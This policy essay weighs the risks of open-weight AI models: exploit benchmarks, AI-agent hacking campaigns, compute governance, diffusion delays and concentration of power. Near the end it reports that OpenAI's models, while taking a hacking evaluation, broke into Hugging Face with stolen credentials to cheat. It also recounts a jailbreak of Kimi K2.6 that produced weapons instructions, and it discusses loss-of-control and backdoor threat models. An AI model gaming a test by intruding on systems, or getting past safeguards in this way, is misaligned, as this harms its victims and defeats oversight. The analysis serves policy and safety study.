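This was a much better test than questioning the safety-trained version, but OpenAI was still evaluating its own model, and later training methods could make the same model more capable. The comparison with o3 also covers only ability. Someone who wanted o3's help with an attack had to get past its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring, so a somewhat weaker model without either could be more useful. The comparison with other open-weight models avoids this problem, but it can miss the total increase in risk when each release adds only a little.

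### Models that don't refuse

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

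GLM-5.2 is therefore more useful than a stronger model that declines to help, at least for someone who doesn't know how to get around refusals. The Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's remaining limits.

The lack of refusals doesn't depend on open weights. A company could run an equally permissive closed service, though it could tighten the rules later. SaferAI's result is weaker evidence about biological weapons than about hacking, because an answer to a dual-use biology question might not help anyone complete the laboratory work.

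### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Four closed models available to the public had already completed the same simulated attack, and the best closed models succeeded much more often than K3. K3 added to the risk by making the ability available without the safeguards that restrict those models' users.

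K3 was also modestly better than GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. On ExploitBench, a test of 41 Chrome flaws, K3 built no complete exploit but scored 32% for partial progress, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI call their findings preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a few weeks later, and it did produce complete exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested it against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations for defensive work.

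| Model | Weights | Tested by | Attempts | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open | UK AISI / CAISI | 41 | 0 |
| Most capable closed models (average) | closed | UK AISI / CAISI | 41 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | Anthropic | 410 | 50 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | Anthropic | 410 | 56 |

The two pairs of tests may have used different settings, so only comparisons within each pair are reliable. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that GLM-5.3's release is concerning, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, Anthropic had little commercial reason to report that a free model nearly equalled its own restricted one.

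UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. It counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. If the lag is four to seven months, open-weight models would reach that level between August and November. GLM-5.3 came close to it at the early end of that range, at least on ExploitBench.

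### Turning security fixes into exploits

Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches their users. During that gap, an attacker can study the fix, find the flaw it repairs, and attack people who haven't received the update. This used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time.

*AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, published by Epoch AI on 29 October 2026, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for the Firefox browser. The researchers told the model which version to target and gave it access to the public code changes made since. It built working exploits for all six releases they tried, for about $1,000 each. If a user opened a malicious web page, the exploit could read a file from their computer. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study,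 adds that each exploit took the model between 12 and 48 hours.

The method may be less dependable than its six-out-of-six success rate suggests. Every exploit also relied on the same further, unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, so later versions could be harder to attack. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed.

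GLM-5.3 can do more against Chrome when people choose the flaws. In Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into an exploit after eight hours of work. This cost about $20 and took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Combining known flaws is much easier than finding suitable ones among a browser's recent changes.

A closed model could have done this kind of work. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and that public Claude models could build some with their safeguards off. That success rate isn't comparable with GLM-5.3's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fixes in each release. But few people can use Mythos Preview, and the public Claude models normally have their safeguards on, whereas anyone with about $1,000 can use GLM-5.3. Most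 of the added risk in this case therefore comes from wider access.

Neither study shows that criminals are attacking people this way. Browser makers can also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help against attacks that use any model, open or closed.

### The attacks on 200 organisations

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October 2026 that a hacking group linked to China had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group used a program called ARTEX, which ran mostly on a DeepSeek model and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

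The number of victims is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations' systems. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) cites a figure of about 140, which the company gave to the news site CyberScoop. That figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in.

The agents mainly let the group work faster and at a larger scale. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a person hacking by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar, and a human operator gave instructions at important points. A Google researcher quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

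The group may not have needed open weights. ARTEX is separate from the model that drives it, and its documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear from press accounts of CrowdStrike's report whether the group ran DeepSeek's model on its own machines or paid for a service. CrowdStrike referred to "commercially available" models, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. If the group bought access from DeepSeek, it didn't use the published weights, and DeepSeek could have closed the group's account.

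The group's choice of model probably had more to do with weak safeguards and price. Charles Li of TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, says in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". They also want Western models, but those models' safeguards are much harder to get around. As of August, TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

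The price differences between models are large. In one intrusion, the agents that planned the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the costs AISI estimated for its own network tests, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $640 with GLM-5.2 and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6. At Moonshot AI's list price for K3, they would cost $4,200, before any discount for repeated text. These comparisons are rough, since the campaign CrowdStrike reported may have used a different DeepSeek model, but they suggest that an attacker with 200 targets would have good reason to accept a weaker model.

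The model could therefore still do harm despite being months behind the frontier. A cheap model that can carry out known techniques is enough against an organisation with old passwords or unpatched software. The lag gives defenders more protection against attacks that only the strongest models can carry out.

A permissive closed service would probably have served this group about as well. But if every service banned such a group, published weights would let it rent GPUs and run the model itself. That would take more money and skill, but CrowdStrike's figures suggest that this group had enough of both to run operations against many governments at once.

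Smaller attackers are using ARTEX too. CrowdStrike attributed an earlier campaign against South Korean financial institutions to someone probably acting alone, and Google had seen extortion gangs use the program since late August. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October up to its report. Some of that increase may come from better detection, and the totals don't separate open-weight models from closed ones.

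### Monitoring, banning and repairing

A closed provider that finds misuse can ban the people responsible and improve its safeguards for all users at once. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned the accounts linked to possible biological weapons work, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen Claude's protections.

Over about a week, the security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and had it produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons, although nobody appears to have tested whether they would work. Mindgard told Moonshot AI but had received no answer when CBS News published the story. Moonshot AI could fix its own service, but it couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded or see whether anyone was using the same method on them.

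A developer may still have some influence over how a model is used after releasing its weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies hosting a model know which model their customers are using, so its developer could work with them to monitor misuse. This would not cover machines that users control themselves. Withdrawing published files achieves little. ARTEX's developer took down the program's code in October because of its misuse, but copies still circulate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

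Monitoring has limits for closed models as well. The security firm TeamT5 found that a hacking group had used Anthropic's Claude Code to move through the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. CyCraft, another security firm, found that a company selling hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Misuse is hard to detect partly because searching a program for flaws looks much the same whether the person plans to repair them or exploit them. A provider that blocks too few of these requests helps attackers, but blocking too many hinders defenders, as Hugging Face discovered.

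The difference in monitoring also distorts the evidence, because Anthropic can count the accounts it bans but nobody can count the misuse of models run on private machines. Researchers learned about the ChatGPT case because they found thousands of the company's screenshots on a shared drive that anyone could open. A shortage of documented cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

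### Releases without adequate tests

Tests before release could make up for some of this missing information, but few developers do them thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, which overlook risks specific to published weights. It proposes a set of more suitable approaches and finds that only one family fulfilled the first four, while most fulfilled none.

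Outsiders therefore can't tell from the developers' evaluations how much most of these models added to the risk, especially after someone has removed their safeguards or trained them further. Without those measurements, nobody can add up the increases from one release to the next. The other 36 families aren't necessarily dangerous. Some may be too weak to help with anything serious, and a developer can run tests without publishing them.

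Government institutes have begun to test some of the strongest models themselves. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their first findings about Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights.

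## The argument that high training costs make AI safer

The concentration argument is that high training costs make AI safer by limiting how many developers a government has to watch. A government can test a model before its release only if it knows who is training it, which is easier if few developers can afford to train a frontier model. The argument still applies to the training of new models, but not to models whose weights anyone can download. For those, high costs at most give people some time to prepare.

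### The steps of the argument

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, supply most of the reasoning. It has five steps:

1. Training a model with frontier capabilities takes a very large amount of compute.
2. Only a few organisations can therefore train one.
3. Governments can see these organisations and regulate them.
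4. The organisations keep control of the models they make.
5. So governing these few organisations governs the risk from frontier AI.

Sastry and colleagues explain why compute is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, and talent is hard to measure. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them and an owner can stop other people from using them. Few companies can make the best ones. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when they wrote. A government can therefore find out who is training large models, influence who gets chips, and cut off a developer that breaks the rules.

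Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls this way of thinking the "Big Compute" paradigm. Kembery adds that training compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities, so regulators can decide before a model is finished whether it needs testing. The paper also describes the assumption that publishing the weights, design and training data of such an expensive model would be "financial suicide". But high training costs don't keep weights private by themselves, since Moonshot AI, Meta and Alibaba have since published the weights of very expensive models and had commercial reasons for doing so.

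### How governments could check training runs

Shavit designed a system for governments to verify that nobody is secretly breaking rules on large training runs. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training would have produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that developers couldn't hide any.

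The model for inspecting AI training is nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, and international inspectors check which one a country is making. Useful and dangerous AI models can likewise be trained on the same hardware, so inspectors would need to know what the chips had been used for. A government could then require approval for certain training runs and grant it only to developers with good protection against theft.

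Shavit acknowledges that once someone has trained a model in breach of the rules, other people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs. He calls preventing this a major challenge and leaves it outside his proposal. Using hardware to enforce rules on how people use models would mean monitoring their personal computers, which he considers ethically unacceptable. He also thinks developers should openly publish many kinds of model, and wants to restrict only the training of those that would cause substantial harm.

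Sastry and colleagues treat the ease of copying as a reason to regulate development. They expect regulators to struggle to find every copy of a model, because running one copy takes little compute and people can share or steal the weights. A single copy could also do harm far beyond the place where it runs, for example by designing a pathogen that other people make. Rules on how models are used would therefore come too late for the worst risks. This version of the argument is harder to refute because it requires governments to act before developers give up control of their models, rather than requiring developers to keep that control forever.

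The nuclear comparison has the same limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is physically hard to get. Chips are a similar bottleneck for someone training a frontier model, but not for someone who downloads K3, which has already been trained.

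### What a release changes

New frontier capabilities take a lot of compute, but any particular capability tends to take less as time passes. Sastry and colleagues expect the compute needed to match a given model, such as GPT-4, to fall while the compute needed to reach the frontier rises. Kimi K2.5, for example, matched the older Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with far less compute. Some specialised models never needed much compute. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A similar model that helped people design pathogens could escape a rule aimed at large training runs.

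The number of organisations that can train a frontier model depends on how much compute counts as frontier. Epoch AI named five companies at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. But *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. An open-weight release gives other developers a trained model to build on, but it doesn't give them chips, so the number who can make the best models stays small.

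Governments can spot the largest clusters more easily than the smaller ones that efficient training needs. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100 GPUs draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. At the same power per chip, the 2,048 GPUs that trained DeepSeek-V3 would draw about 2.6 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. Shavit warns that developers already own hundreds of thousands of chips without the security features his system needs. Training runs small enough to fit on unmonitored chips could go unnoticed.

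A government can also know about a developer without being able to regulate it. American officials know that Moonshot AI exists and roughly what it can train, but the company answers to the Chinese government. The argument is strongest if the main governments agree on rules, and Shavit designed his system partly so that rivals could check each other's compliance.

The argument's claim that developers keep control of the models they make is wrong. A developer gives up that control deliberately when it publishes a model's weights, and can lose it accidentally if the weights leak. In 2023, someone leaked Meta's first Llama model online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Once the weights are public, rules for the developer no longer control how other people use the model.

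A government that controls the few organisations able to train frontier models can still control future releases if it acts before the weights are published.

### Four risks the argument is meant to reduce

People apply the concentration argument to several dangers, and releasing a model's weights affects each differently. The argument fails most clearly for misuse by outsiders, because a developer can't monitor or ban someone running a published model at home. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that detection of AI misuse for weapons of mass destruction "has gone out the window" now that capable models no longer need a connection to a huge data centre. This is true of models running on private machines, but not of those running on commercial hosts.

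The lag and the cost of running many copies still provide some protection against misuse. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute rules will do less about small deployments when weights are easy to get, but they still expect the rules to help identify who can run models at the largest scale.

Accidents during training happen on the developer's own machines, before it has anything to publish. Sastry and colleagues note that a model in internal use could be especially dangerous, since it may be able to reach private code and even its own weights. Releasing older weights does little to change this risk, so the argument that high training costs make AI safer largely holds for training accidents. Other companies may train a published model further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, but a run of that size is large enough to monitor. Monitoring would miss the many small fine-tuning runs, but these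 are probably less likely to produce a surprising new capability.

But having few developers doesn't make them careful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the companies that governments watch most closely. Shavit worries that rivals will cut corners on testing to get ahead of each other, even when all would prefer to be more cautious. High costs can make it easier to agree on common precautions because fewer developers have to agree, as long as each can check that the others are complying. The developers or their governments still have to make that agreement.

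Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. The developer of a closed model can shut down its servers, and a cloud company can cut off a customer whose system is causing harm. Nobody can shut down every copy of a published model, and some people running it may take no precautions.

A common reply is that the leading developers will have stronger models, which could help contain a weaker one that has escaped control. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, take this possibility seriously but argue that if advanced models are hard to control, defenders can't safely rely on them either. The reply also assumes that the danger from a model depends on how far it is behind the frontier. If every model above some level of capability were uncontrollable, a published model above that level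 would be dangerous however far behind it was.

High training costs could still make AI safer by keeping the group of frontier developers small enough to slow AI down together. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause would probably work only while few organisations had the dangerous capability. Developers could pause frontier training even after an open-weight release, but the pause wouldn't remove the weights people had already downloaded or stop them from improving those models.

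A long pause would also become harder to enforce. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in a language model halves every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. Over a two-year pause it would fall by a factor of

2^(24 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 7.

A ban on training runs above a set size would have to lower its limit about sevenfold to keep blocking the same capability. Efficiency might improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers test many new methods on large clusters. But published models could speed up these improvements by helping people outside the large companies with the research.

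### One release is enough

Even if most developers keep their weights private, a single release makes a capability available to everyone. Özcan and colleagues note that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one after very little testing. Suppose that *n* developers can each make a model with some dangerous capability, and that each independently publishes it with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of them does so is

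1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each developer publishes | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

With ten developers, keeping the chance that at least one publishes below 10% would require each to have only about a 1% chance of publishing. The number of capable developers also grows as training gets cheaper, so a level of caution that is enough in the first year may not be enough in the third.

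Real developers differ in their willingness to publish much more than those in the table. Suppose one of five developers has a 90% chance of publishing and the other four have a 1% chance each. The chance that at least one publishes is then 90.4%, and it would fall only to 90% if the other four never published. The chance of a release therefore depends almost entirely on the developer most willing to publish, and extra caution from companies that already keep their best models closed does little to reduce it.

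The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in 2016. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Even if all of them mean well, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. Suppose that a release would do one unit of net harm, and that each developer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly judge the release beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

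One remedy is for a developer that wants to publish a model to ask why others in the same position haven't. This helps only if the developers disagree because of an honest mistake. A developer may also publish because it gains customers or prestige while other people bear the risk, and reflection wouldn't correct that. The unilateralist's curse also applies only if the release is harmful. If the model is beneficial, it is an advantage that one willing developer is enough to release it.

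Developers don't make these decisions independently either, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of a release. If they all made the same choice, the chance would stay at 20% however many developers there were. If no two ever published at the same time, five developers with a 20% chance each would make a release certain.

The real pattern has something of both. The Chinese government could stop many of these developers at once. Suppose that it forbids releases half the time, and that each developer publishes with a probability of 40% when it is allowed to. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one release is

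0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%,

compared with 67% if they decided independently. With ten developers it rises only to about 50%. Competition can work in the opposite direction, because a developer may attract more attention with a release when its rivals have stopped publishing.

Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, so that no developer could act alone. They call the idea speculative and suitable only for extreme cases. Each added veto makes it more likely that a run will be blocked. If five parties each have a veto and each independently uses it 20% of the time, at least one of them blocks the run 67% of the time. That could stop many harmless or useful projects, and it would give each party a lot of power.

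### How much time high costs buy

High training costs can make AI safer by delaying the spread of a dangerous capability, even if they can't prevent it. This is the best way to fix the concentration argument, because it allows for developers eventually losing control of what they know how to make.

Pilz and colleagues explain the delay with two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model each year. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and tend to be further ahead by the time others reach those capabilities.

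A rough calculation gives the length of the delay when nobody publishes weights. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 24 months. Combined with the 8.4-month estimate for algorithms, the cost of training a model to a given level halves every

1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/8.4) ≈ 6.2 months.

The table applies this to a model that costs $100 million to train. The ranges come from the uncertainty about algorithms.

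| Budget | Time until it can pay for the same performance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 21 months | 14–28 months |
| $1 million | 41 months | 29–56 months |
| $10,000 | 7 years | 5–9 years |

These estimated waits could be too short, since leading companies increasingly keep their best methods secret, or too long for a follower that distils a rival's model. But releasing the weights shortens all of them. The lag of four to eight months is the same for every budget, apart from the cost of running the model. Published weights bring the capability forward by roughly a year for a company with $10 million and by about six years for someone with $10,000. A release therefore removes most of the delay that high costs would otherwise impose on the people with the least money.

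In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks society should concentrate on using the time that remains, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Helen Toner* defines this as the period between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. She considers using this time more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop capabilities from spreading. Bernardi and colleagues offer support for this view, noting that as training gets cheaper, controls on a fixed level of capability would have to cover ever smaller organisations and might one day apply to individual citizens.

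The buffer is useful only if defenders know it has begun. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to make leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results. If the lag after a discovery is six months and the developer keeps the discovery secret for four, defenders have only two months left. A developer can lengthen the useful period by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Publishing weights ends the period at once, so Pilz and colleagues prefer that developers share advanced weights only with trusted researchers.

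### Which defences can be ready in time

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds of measure. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away secrets. The company could make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and plant false documents among its files to mislead a thief. None of these measures depends on which model the criminal uses or who made it.

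A company can do all of this within a few months, so the measured lag is long enough for simple defences that one organisation controls. Fixing a known software flaw can take even less time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their stronger models to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the models became equally good, the leaders would have more chips and could search more software at once.

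The results from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview disclosed that a model could turn Firefox's security fixes into exploits, but defenders had not fixed this weakness by the time the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do the same. Epoch AI's similar attempt on Chrome failed.

Defences take longer when many organisations have to act. Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup systems and rapid repair plans for critical infrastructure such as power networks. An operator can write a repair plan in weeks, but installing duplicate equipment or replacing old control systems probably takes years. Upgrades are probably just as slow for hospitals and small businesses that run outdated software and have few technical staff. A lag of four to eight months is too short for these organisations unless they have already started.

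Biological attacks may be harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues warn that some technologies favour the attacker, so a better model may not help the defender much. A model that predicts protein behaviour very well might still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Medical defences are also slow to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and nobody can start on a vaccine for a new pathogen before identifying it.

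Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling the physical things an attacker would need, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting some laboratory equipment. This could prevent an attack even if the attacker could get instructions from any model. Suppliers in many countries would have to cooperate, since an attacker could order from any that didn't check. Setting that up could easily take several years.

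For defences that are slow to put in place, the starting date matters more than the lag between closed and open-weight models. If a defence takes three years and open-weight models follow closed ones after six months, work has to begin two and a half years before the first closed model has the capability. Governments would then have to pay for the defence based on a forecast, before any developer could show them a dangerous model.

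## The argument that concentrated control is the greater danger

The high costs that limit how many developers a government has to watch also leave the most powerful AI in few hands. Some people think this is the greater danger, and that publishing weights helps to prevent it. Their argument has three premises:

1. The few who control frontier AI could gain power that nobody else can check.
2. Published weights spread the same capability to many other people.
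3. Those people can use it to restrain the few.

Published weights make it hard for a company or government to cut people off from AI, but they do much less to balance the power of an organisation that owns a thousand times as many chips.

### How control of AI could become political power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seeking to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and other staff, any of whom could refuse. AI systems that could do their work would weaken that check. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later uses. A small group could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design.

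Publishing weights mainly addresses exclusive access. It wouldn't stop a president from giving orders to loyal machines. If the army used a published model, outsiders could examine it, which could help expose a secret loyalty. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a similar argument about finding hidden backdoors in open models. But an army would probably train the model further and keep its version secret.

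Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and sharing capabilities among several independent groups. Neither measure requires a developer to publish anything, because a legislature or a court could use a closed model too.

Power could also concentrate without a coup, if AI made a few people much richer or made it harder for everyone else to understand what was happening. Cheap open-weight models might slow the concentration of wealth by limiting what the leading companies can charge.

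### Zuckerberg's essay and the July letter

In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argues that spreading AI restrains the powerful. If only one person had an AI lawyer far better than any human one, he writes, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to repair their systems. Zuckerberg considers it most dangerous for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

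Most of Zuckerberg's plan doesn't involve published weights. Meta would run a free personal agent for billions of people and auction extra compute to those who want more. Those users would depend on Meta, much as users of Claude depend on Anthropic. He promises to publish only "some" models, and Meta had earlier withheld Muse Spark's weights on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. The developer and blogger Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Meta's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but an argument for wide access doesn't automatically support open weights.

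The July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* addresses weights more directly. Its signatories accept that developers lose control of a model after release and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models is also risky, because those models can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders can't see. They say open weights allow many more researchers to look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

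Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the debut of Kimi K3, after which the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese developers. The version Nvidia published on 24 July had 25 signatories. PPC Land's report on Anthropic's 27 July response gave the number as 77. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 on 2 August, and a day later Microsoft, which hosts a copy of the letter, put the total at more than 270. Later signatories included Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX, but Anthropic never signed.

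The list of signatories shows how widely the industry opposes restrictions. It is weaker evidence that they want to share frontier AI, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model, and OpenAI and Google signed it while still keeping their best models closed.

### The same model with a thousand times as many copies

Suppose a developer publishes its best model on the day it finishes training. The developer runs a million copies, and a user of the public weights, perhaps a large university, runs a thousand. At K3's list prices, running a thousand copies as agents around the clock costs about $2.1 million a month, and running a million costs $2.1 billion a month, or $25 billion a year. That is about half of what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026, so the example isn't far-fetched.

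The value of the extra copies depends on how much of a job has to be done in sequence. A standard rule in computing, Amdahl's law, gives the speed-up over a single copy as

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*),

where *s* is the share of the work that must be done in sequence and *N* is the number of copies.

| Share done in sequence | Speed-up with 1,000 copies | Speed-up with 1,000,000 copies | Developer's advantage |
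|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 2 times |
| 1% | 91 | 100 | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 19.6 | 20.0 | 1.02 times |

The public holder does surprisingly well on a single job. In a lawsuit, each step depends on the one before, and courts limit how much either side can file. A thousand copies of the same lawyer might therefore serve a client almost as well as a million, which supports Zuckerberg's first example. But the developer could fight a thousand lawsuits at once while the university fought one.

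His hacking example holds up less well. Copies of a model can search different parts of a program separately, so this work is close to the top row. If one copy would need a million hours to find a certain flaw, the developer finds it in an hour, and only the developer knows about it until the university finds it after about 42 days.

A thousand such universities would together have as many copies as the developer, but they would have to divide the work, trust one another and agree on what to look for. Some holders of the public weights would also be criminals. Defence has one advantage, because a single holder who finds and reports a flaw can protect everyone who installs the fix.

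This example also understates the developer's advantage, because the developer would have a newer model as well as more copies, and could train the next one. The AI Frontiers article warns that closed frontier models could lead to "digital feudalism", with everyone else renting AI from a few companies. But it also accepts that if progress depends on scale, only a few well-funded firms will be able to build frontier models, and they may share them only for a time.

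### What Zuckerberg concedes about compute

Zuckerberg accepts much of this. He reassures readers worried about criminals that the police and the military will have more compute, so they can get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". If that is right, a government that turned against its citizens would have the same advantage over them.

He also says that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" to a company. By that standard, open-weight models that trail by four to eight months are a weak counterweight.

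His hardest case is an AI system that improves itself. In the essay for Meta, he imagines one that gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of power. If such a system had a share *x* of the world's compute, it would outweigh everyone else combined when

100*x* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1%.

Zuckerberg suggests that several companies might reach this point at about the same time and check one another. He also wants companies like Meta to build enough compute to stay competitive while devoting most of it to people's own goals. Both remedies depend on what the owners of large clusters do. Publishing the weights of an earlier model would help very little, because the improvement would be in methods that nobody outside these companies had seen.

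### How Hugging Face investigated the July attack

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in is the clearest case of defenders using open weights. OpenAI explained that its models were taking a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to cheat. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, describes the attack from the target's side. A malicious dataset let the intruder run code on one machine. The intruder then collected more credentials and spread through several clusters of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible. Its monitoring, which also used AI, had detected the intrusion, but staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events.

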